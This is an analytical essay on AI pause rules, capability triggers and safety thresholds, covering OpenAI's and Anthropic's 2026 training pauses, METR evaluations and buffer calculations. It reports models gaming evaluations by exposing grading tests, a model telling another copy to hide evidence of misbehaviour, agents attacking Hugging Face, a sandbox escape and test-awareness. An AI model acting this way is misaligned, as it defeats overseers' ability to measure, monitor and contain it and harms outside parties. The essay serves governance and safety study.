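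OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic's largest halt was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Later stages of training can continue, so much of the route to stronger models remains open. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic also continues. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei concedes in his notes that this research will offset some of the delay, but by no means all.

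He also argues that six weeks is a substantial concession when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR independently estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a complete six-week standstill as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year earlier. Only pretraining has stopped, so the actual loss is smaller, and nobody has published an estimate of it.

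Several news reports confused the pretraining delay with two other halts described in the same essay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the passages it quotes from Amodei describe the release hold separately. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Neither halt has a stated end date. The release hold was recent, because Anthropic had released models during the preceding months, including updates to its most advanced lines, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

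The hold on internal use matters because a company's own researchers can use a model to speed up AI development before the public has access to it. A company that delays only the public release postpones its income from the model but not much of that speedup. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones.

### Conditions written during the pause

While the work was on hold, OpenAI wrote the standard its framework had lacked for the Critical level. In the weeks after the attack, it set stronger requirements for isolating its research systems from one another and from the internet, extended its monitoring, and asked for more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It delayed the larger runs, it said, "while we established higher bars".

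Part of this was probably unavoidable, because the attack exposed weaknesses that nobody had listed beforehand, and a resumption condition drafted in June might have missed them. OpenAI described a similar case on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A few staff who had been given access to a model trained for very long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI learned about the failures by using the model, which is learning by scaling, and the pause gave it time to act on them.

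However, a developer that writes a condition during a pause already knows what it loses with each week of delay and which repairs it can finish soon. It can therefore choose a standard it is about to meet, perhaps without intending to. A standard written before the pause may be out of date by the time it applies, but nobody fitted it to the release schedule. One compromise would be to set minimum requirements beforehand and let the developer add to them during the pause but not remove any.

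OpenAI's terms were fairly specific about the kind of work required, including isolated environments and monitoring that takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covers. But they did not specify a result that would have kept the run on hold. OpenAI wrote that smaller runs would "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not say how much evidence would be enough. It later published some of its findings. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of trials when OpenAI removed its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, but readers learned of the test after the big run had restarted, and they had no pass mark to compare the result with.

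Anthropic's terms are looser. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It will extend the delay if "we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay therefore has a review date and can run past six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* lists considerable work in the meantime: restricted computing environments for the most sensitive models, more than 18,000 security problems found and fixed, and well over 100 people moving to safety and security teams. These figures measure effort and don't specify the level of security that would let pretraining begin.

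### Who decided that the work could resume

In August OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results. On 28 August it restarted the largest run, reporting that the new safety and security requirements were in place. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it released Astra on 3 September. The escape that triggered the next pause came 23 days after the restart. OpenAI had designed its new controls so that a single compromised task or service would not be enough to give internet access, but a configuration error gave a research model limited access. Kahn writes that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack "proved insufficient". The escape shows that OpenAI was too confident in its research environments at the end of August, but not that the restarted run was the one that failed or that an outside reviewer would have spotted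 the error.

OpenAI tested harder the second time. Its post of 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes offline environments and a large campaign of simulated attacks. According to the passages in The Tribune, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This finding doesn't rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that sets off an alarm. That may be an acceptable standard for a closely watched training run, provided that the alarm leads to a shutdown in time.

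Outsiders had little chance to object, because OpenAI published this account 22 days after training had resumed. One day before the post appeared, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review shows that outside experts can find faults a company has missed, but it did not give them a say in when training resumed.

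Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture have evaluators working inside the company with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully honoured it, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The decision about January is still Anthropic's.

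It is also difficult to check whether the pretraining delay is real. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asks whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. An outsider who does not know when the next run was due to start cannot tell a delay from an ordinary gap between runs. Other commenters reply that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower and ruin Anthropic's reputation for very little gain. That is a fair reason to think the delay is real, but a weaker reason to trust the restart, because a company can sincerely believe that its safeguards are ready and be wrong, as OpenAI was in August.

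## Whether the triggers detect danger in time

A developer can follow its pause rule exactly and still fail to stop in time if the trigger never fires. A capability trigger works only if the danger shows up as an ability that somebody can measure, the test draws that ability out of the model, the result arrives before the model is in a position to do harm, and someone acts on the result.

The trigger works only if all four conditions hold, so small weaknesses in each can make it unreliable. If each condition holds 80 percent of the time, given that the ones before it held, the trigger works 41 percent of the time. At 60 percent each, it works 13 percent of the time, barely above the 12 percent at which waiting a year stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. Nobody knows the real figures, but events in 2025 and 2026 put all four conditions in doubt.

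### Tests without enough hard tasks

Much of the public evidence on what models can do comes from METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and has models attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. With t for the human time, the curve has the form

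p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the 50 percent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model itself usually finishes much faster.

To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, curves with very different values of h fit the results about equally well, and the test suite is saturated. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

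The next difficulty came in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to expose the tests used to grade its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these cheating attempts.

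| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to make a best guess, but a trend can't reveal a sudden departure from it, which is what is most important for a trigger to catch.

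Even well inside the suite's range, the figures are rough. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human completion times could cut the horizons of frontier models by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may mislead a developer that uses horizon growth to predict when a model will reach a threshold.

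Benchmarks can also exaggerate ability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and argues that models manage much shorter tasks in real, messy work than the chart suggests. If he is right, triggers built on tidy benchmarks may fire early for dangers that involve a lot of messy work, such as running a laboratory. They are less likely to fire early for cyberattacks, because a program can often check whether a break-in succeeded, as it can in the benchmarks.

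METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, METR's researchers scored evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this are again hard enough for the strongest models to fail, but they need human judges, so a developer that relies on them will probably wait longer for results.

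### Why a low score proves little

A model that completes a dangerous task honestly has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may have the ability too. The failure may be due to a poor prompt, a missing tool, too little computing time or a refusal to help. An honest score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Cheating can raise a score above the model's ability, and so can contamination, where the model has already seen the answers in training.

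Elicitation aims to bring a model's measured performance closer to what it can actually do. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks. At this stage it chooses the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fixes spurious failures. It then runs every task in the main set six times and checks whether the model had a large enough computing budget. For Sol, OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and let it read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra reflect the wider access that the company gives defenders, because the default version blocks some of the work.

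The gap can be large. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving finished models, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have raised the score as much. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models, so the remaining gains may be smaller. The review also covered ordinary benchmarks rather than weapons or cyberattacks.

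METR's whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, but users who want a dangerous result can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and they can use techniques invented after the developer's test. A model that was safely below a threshold in January may therefore exceed it in June without further training by its developer.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, and such actions became much rarer. But the researchers also found that the trained models reasoned more often about being tested, and that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

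This finding concerns what models tend to do. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately failing a test, which would directly prevent a capability trigger from firing. The Apollo result does not show that models are doing this in dangerous-capability tests.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was so visible, because OpenAI would probably notice something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

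The same difficulty applies to the test modelled on the July attack. Sol often went after forbidden targets in that test, and Astra never did. Astra may have become better at respecting limits or better at recognising a trap, and either would produce the same count of attempts. According to METR, no ordinary test before release can establish which is true. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, including records of how the model behaves in daily use.

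### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Many results are ambiguous. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that a model's risk is low, but passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

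A quick test stops being useful in this zone even if it worked well before. Suppose that 4 percent of models are dangerous and that 99 percent of dangerous models pass the test. If only 20 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous to 17 percent, and a fail lowers it to about 0.05 percent. Once 95 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance only to 4.2 percent, so the developer has to rely on what it believed before the test.

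Companies have responded by changing what counts as a trigger. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the lower standard of safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under this rule, a developer must act if it cannot show that its model is far enough from them, even if it has not shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and describes its approach to unclear cases as precautionary.

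This kind of precaution is easiest when the required safeguards are practical. Anthropic could build classifiers to block dangerous requests at reasonable cost. The higher levels of its policy could have required protection against the most capable state attackers, a security standard that a RAND report cited by Anthropic describes as "currently not possible". A company that must meet such a standard whenever it cannot rule out danger may have to stop for years on weak evidence. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. It gave the zone of ambiguity as one of three reasons for restructuring the policy in February 2026.

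OpenAI took 25 days to resolve its own ambiguous case. It reached a "cannot rule out" finding on Astra on 7 August, based on several days of preliminary internal evaluations and expert assessments, and placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September.

In between, OpenAI gathered evidence that could show whether Astra was very capable or only good at tests. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could not measure any greater ability. OpenAI also suspected contamination. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and it combined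 several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

The company tightened its controls on 7 August. A rule that required proof would have left Astra running under the old controls for those 25 days, until September.

### Results that arrive after the exposure

Some tests take so long that developers have newer models by the time the results arrive. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence on biology, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the end. If the time horizon doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace, it grows nearly threefold during a six-month study. Even if the result would have justified a pause for the old model, the developer then has to extrapolate it to the new one. A developer can leave a safety buffer for this delay only if it knows roughly how long the delay will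 be.

The same thing happened with research automation. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Anthropic has set a threshold that its models reach once they double the pace of its AI research. In August 2026 the company reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR later found that progress had roughly doubled in speed as of October, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate.

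METR published this on 5 November. The models behind the speedup had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A trigger tied to public release would have missed them, because the risk from AI-assisted research begins when a company's own staff use a model.

It isn't certain that Anthropic has crossed its line. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup, which would put AI's own contribution at roughly 1.8 times the old pace rather than 2. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company appears to have crossed the line. Anthropic's August statement may have been correct when it was made and out of date by October. The evidence METR found most informative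 is mostly redacted, so outsiders cannot check either judgement properly.

### The July attack and the threshold findings

The Hugging Face attack at first appears to be the clearest case of a late trigger, because it happened almost a month before OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra. The dates of the attack come from OpenAI's technical report on it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | METR reports frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and finds no robust measure of its ability |
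| 9 July | OpenAI's system card treats Sol as High in cybersecurity |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September | OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level |

However, the August finding concerns Astra, which took no part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran on Sol and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. The order of the dates therefore does not show that OpenAI was late to notice Astra's abilities, or that an earlier finding would have prevented the attack.

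A trigger had fired for Sol two days before the attack began, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated the model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI knew that Sol was a capable attacker but did not adequately protect the environment where its agents were running, so the failure was mainly in acting on the result rather than in measuring ability. OpenAI says that, based on later testing, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Its monitoring had not covered every research run in which models used tools, and it took about a week to learn what its agents had done.

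Arguably, the threshold was also in the wrong place. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical, the only level at which its framework halts training, yet agents running on Sol helped break into another company. A model that ignores its limits and runs in a weak sandbox can cause a serious incident without reaching the highest level of ability. How much the unnamed model contributed matters to this argument, because if it was much stronger than Sol, an earlier finding about it might have led OpenAI to run the evaluation differently.

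METR's June report contained a different kind of warning. It described a model that attacked the software around a task instead of doing the task, a tendency that no capability threshold covers. OpenAI later designed its trap test to look for much the same behaviour. Hindsight can make the warning seem stronger than it was, because the cheating METR saw was inside its own evaluations and METR did not conclude that an attack was likely.

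The July attack also happened during a dangerous-capability test. In the earlier numerical example, testing could only reduce exposure. In July the company created exposure by running the test, so any rule that requires more tests before a scaling step must also specify how securely the developer will run them.

### Early warnings and the absence of a catastrophe

Defenders of capability triggers can point out that the precautionary ones fired before any catastrophe. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its models needed them. In June 2025, OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology. By its own account, it also restricted Astra weeks before it was sure.

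This is a real achievement and counters the claim that companies will act only after a disaster. It is weaker evidence that the triggers would catch a dangerous model. If each of five scaling steps carried a 4 percent chance of catastrophe and no trigger worked, the chance of getting through all five unharmed would still be 82 percent. A good record over a few steps is therefore likely whether or not the triggers work. More useful evidence would come from trials in which a developer gives its testers a model with a known hidden ability and counts how often they find it.

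### Incidents and retroactive commitments

The July attack led OpenAI to stop work sooner than any capability finding did, which is an argument for including incidents among the triggers in pause rules. Developers can respond to an incident without having a benchmark with enough hard tasks. An incident also shows what a model did in real conditions, and it may persuade outsiders who would dismiss a disputed test score. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms already applies this approach on a small scale.

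Incidents are useful as triggers when small failures come before large ones and somebody notices the small ones. For example, a sandbox escape that does limited damage is a good warning of a worse escape. But there may be no small version of a biological attack to learn from, and waiting for a successful attack to serve as the warning is not acceptable. Incident triggers therefore suit failures of control better than the rare, discrete catastrophes for which Karnofsky designed tripwires. They also depend on the developer detecting the incident, which took a week in July.

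A written incident rule could still weaken over time as people get used to behaviour that once alarmed them. As a remedy, the essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as though they had written if-then commitments several years ago, and do what they would have promised then. Its imagined list from 2020 calls for a pause if AI appears deceptive or misaligned, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent. The essay argues that models have now done or nearly done all of these things, and that development should stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place. It adds that a model only has to look potentially dangerous for the pause to apply.

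The July attack met the containment condition in practice, not just in a toy example. But anyone who writes such a list today knows which conditions models have already met, and can choose ones that are certain to trigger a pause. Since 2020, many models with some ability to act as agents have also been used without causing a catastrophe, so a sensible person might have dropped the condition about agents because of the evidence rather than out of complacency. The proposed condition for resuming is also difficult, since safety researchers may never agree and the essay does not specify whose agreement counts.

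The idea works better with commitments that companies actually wrote. When a developer relaxes a threshold or drops a promise to pause, it could publish the old rule beside the new one and state whether the old rule would now require a halt. If so, it would have to explain what it had learned that made the halt unnecessary. Readers could then see whether the only thing that had changed was that a model had come close to the threshold.

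## Where to place a threshold

A developer that sets a threshold very low will halt while its models are still too weak to do serious harm. It gives up the benefits of the next step and may learn little during the pause, because the dangerous behaviour it wants to study does not exist yet. A very high threshold lets the developer see how stronger models behave, but only by training and running models that may already be dangerous. The right threshold depends on how fast models improve while the developer tests and reacts, and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

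### The safety buffer

Suppose first that the developer knows the level K at which models become dangerous. It tests at regular intervals, and in the worst case a model passes the trigger the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next one, and then the developer needs time to finish testing, decide and stop the work. Let R be the testing interval plus this response time, in months. If capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) over the whole delay. The trigger T must therefore satisfy

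T ≤ K / (m × 2^(R/D)),

where m is an allowance for measurement error and equals 1 for a perfect test. The number under the line is the safety buffer, expressed as a ratio.

There are several estimates of how fast METR's time horizon doubles. It doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. In METR's January 2026 figures, it doubled every 89 days from 2024, and later estimates are around 4 months. In the table, R is the time between tests plus two months for the response, with no allowance for measurement error. R is therefore 5 months with tests every three months and 8 months with tests every six.

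| Doubling time | Buffer, R = 5 months | Buffer, R = 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 89 days | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Measurement error can matter more than growth. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. With a 4-month doubling time and an R of 5 months, the trigger should be 67 hours. But METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval that reached 40 hours, about 3.5 times as high. If m is 3.5, the trigger drops to 19 hours. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, so a developer would still need harder test tasks or an even lower trigger.

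Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar precaution in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written after sixteen AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. They say a developer could compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the average. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the developer should test again with a larger sample. A larger sample narrows the interval and reduces m, which lets the developer scale further at the same level of safety.

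A time horizon is only a proxy for danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, and a model's ability to help somebody grow a pathogen may improve faster or slower than its time horizon. Doubling the horizon also need not double the harm. The formula assumes smooth growth, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If a new model's jump exceeds the buffer, frequent tests of its predecessors will not help.

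### The intervals Anthropic wrote down

In its first scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) measured the buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the trigger at one-sixth of the level of concern. The buffer was larger than the fourfold increase between tests so that training could continue safely while the tests ran. If effective compute grew fourfold between tests, a factor of 1.5 remained for testing and response.

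An assumed growth rate converts these ratios into months. To explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean, a footnote in Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses the example of compute and algorithms each improving threefold a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 takes 2.2 months. The three-monthly tests would come first, after growth of only 1.7 times, and would leave almost seven months to respond. Compute accumulates much faster within a single training run. A run that has gone on for two months at a steady speed needs only one more month to reach 1.5 times the compute it has used so far, which is why the policy also required tests during training.

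The 2023 policy allowed for tests that triggered too early or too late. If a trigger fired before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If the test was too cautious, the company would write new tests and update the policy before it continued. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the next level's safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

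In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six. According to the changelog published with its current policy, the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. With a 4-month doubling time and two months to respond, the growth part of the buffer must rise from 2.4 to 4. The longer interval is still worthwhile if the extra thoroughness cuts the allowance for measurement error by about 40 percent, for instance from 3.5 to 2.1.

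But the same revision dropped the sixfold buffer and instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect Anthropic's models' abilities. The company explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely what buffer it needed. That is a good reason to distrust the number six, but not to have no number at all, because a developer that is unsure how large a buffer should be needs a more generous one.

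The policy of May 2025 had a more practical buffer. Anthropic treated a model as safely below its two thresholds for automated AI research if the model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model reached this checkpoint, the company would begin testing for the thresholds and aim to have stronger security ready or nearly ready. Such a checkpoint is easy to test and understand. Models have since improved, and even METR's lowest estimate for Sol is above eight hours.

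Anthropic removed the chapter on capability assessment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and under the July version each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A reader relying on these reports could therefore be seven months behind, long enough for capability that doubles every four months to grow by a factor of 3.4. The company also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. None of these reporting deadlines specifies how close to danger the company may get before it must stop work.

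Anthropic set one of its thresholds at a doubled pace of AI progress, and crossing it affects the buffer for all the others. In the footnote's example, doubling means 81-fold growth a year instead of ninefold. This halves the doubling time, D, which squares the growth part of the buffer, raising it from 2.4 to 5.7. A developer that crosses this threshold should therefore also lower its triggers for biology and cybersecurity, or test far more often. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October, which makes this an immediate concern.

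### The costs of a false stop and a miss

So far K has been a known quantity, but nobody knows where danger begins. A developer can only estimate the probability p that its model is already dangerous, and then choose which mistake to risk. If it stops a safe model, it pays C_false, the value of the benefits and learning that it loses. If it continues with a dangerous one, it pays C_miss. Stopping costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and continuing costs p × C_miss. The two are equal when

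p = C_false / (C_false + C_miss),

and the developer should stop at any higher probability. In the earlier example, a safe step brought 9 after a year's wait and a dangerous one lost 200. That gives 9/209, or 4.3 percent.

Estimates of both costs often differ by a factor of ten or more. The table shows the probability of danger at which a developer should stop under several estimates.

| | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 200 | Miss costs 2,000 |
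|---|---|---|---|
| False stop costs 1 | 4.8% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| False stop costs 9 | 31% | 4.3% | 0.45% |
| False stop costs 45 | 69% | 18% | 2.2% |

The stopping probability depends only on the ratio between the loss from a miss and the loss from a false stop. When a miss is much worse, multiplying either loss by ten changes the stopping probability by a factor of nearly ten. Somebody who expects AI to cure diseases soon will assign a large loss to a false stop, while somebody who counts the deaths of future generations will assign a far larger one to a miss, so they can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to stop.

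Even a large disagreement about how bad a miss would be can shift the stopping date by only a few months. Suppose a developer's best guess for the dangerous horizon is 160 hours, and it sees about a two-thirds chance that the true level lies between half and twice that (a bell curve on a scale of doublings). If it stops when the chance of danger reaches 4.3 percent, it stops at 49 hours. If it comes to believe that a miss is ten times worse, it should stop at 26 hours. With a 4-month doubling time, models go from 26 to 49 hours in less than four months. If the developer is instead less sure of its guess, and the two-thirds range runs from a quarter to four times 160 hours, it should stop at 15 hours even if its view of a miss hasn't changed. In this example, research into where danger begins would do more to settle the threshold than agreement about how bad a miss would be. In each case the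 trigger must be set lower still, because models will keep improving until the work stops.

A company's calculation also differs from everyone else's because other people would suffer most of the harm from a miss. If a developer counts only a tenth of the 200, it will not stop until the chance of danger reaches 31 percent. This supports Raman and colleagues' view that companies should not set these thresholds alone. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 percent agreed that third parties should set them.

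Raman and colleagues are less convincing when they write that intolerable risks are "absolute" and that no benefit could justify them. In the formula, this makes the harm from a miss infinite, so a developer must stop at any probability of danger above zero. No test can bring that probability to zero, so a developer that followed this rule literally would never take another step. The threshold they propose in practice is more moderate. It is a "substantial" increase in risk, which is less than a "severe" one but more than the smallest increase a test can detect, because a threshold at the smallest detectable increase would give developers a reason not to look. They define "substantial" only as "something greater than detectable", and their examples of finished thresholds still have x, y and z in place of percentages.

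Their advice on where to be strict fits the formula better. They would set a firm threshold earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because software companies can patch a flaw faster and more cheaply than a country can build physical defences against a pathogen. A miss does more harm when defences are slow. For models whose weights a developer intends to publish, they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. On a scale like the time horizon, that is a buffer of two, which is less than the 2.4 in the table, although other people can go on improving a published model for years.

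A developer can also reduce the loss from a false stop. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training, and to keep existing models available to its partners during one. If such preparation cut the loss from 9 to 1, the developer should stop at a 0.5 percent chance of danger instead of 4.3 percent. A company that borrows heavily against its next release increases the loss and so raises its threshold, regardless of its written policy.

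### When the test itself can do harm

A test can do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Suppose that in the earlier comparison of acting now with testing first, the model again has a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is dangerous, the test has a 30 percent chance of causing the harm.

| Case | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 96% | +9 |
| Dangerous, harm during the test | 1.2% | −200 |
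| Dangerous, test catches it | 2.1% | 0 |
| Dangerous, test misses it | 0.7% | −200 |
| Expected value | | 4.84 |

The value of waiting falls from 6.64 to 4.84, and exposure rises from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. Waiting is still much better than going ahead at once, which is worth 1.6, and it stays better unless the test itself causes the harm in more than 84 percent of dangerous cases. Even a fairly risky test is therefore worth running on a model that is probably safe.

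With a harmless test, waiting and testing had a positive value up to a 15 percent chance of danger. With the risky test, the limit is just under 9 percent. Between those two figures, the developer should hold off on the step and run the test only once it has a safer place to do so. Tests therefore need their own threshold, which the developer can raise by building better containment. This is also a reason to start testing early, while a model that escapes can't do much.

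### Compute, capability, estimated risk and incidents

A threshold has to be a level of something, and the candidates differ in when a developer can know that it has reached one.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to build a "pause button" that would prevent any training run above a compute limit. They reject capability tests as the main trigger because such tests look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and an advanced model may fail in unforeseen ways. Compute is objective and can be known before training begins, so a limit on it applies before the dangerous model exists. They mention proposals that would start closer scrutiny at 10²⁵ operations for a training run, or at 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster of that size, at full speed, would pass the training-run threshold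 in about 28 hours, so inspectors would have to check plans in advance.

Compute is a weak basis for a threshold because it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, developers can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, regulators would have to cut a limit of 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴ within two years. Each cut would make the limit apply to more ordinary projects. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the figure regularly. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. They note that the European Commission can already update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary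 approval.

A compute limit therefore still relies on tests, but they only have to show how much more efficient training has become, which is easier than finding every danger. Saturation and weak elicitation would still affect the results, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the limit would need a substantial safety margin until evaluation improves. A compute limit also does little about small runs. Raman and colleagues point out that intolerable risks do not necessarily require large-scale training, because people can cheaply fine-tune existing open models.

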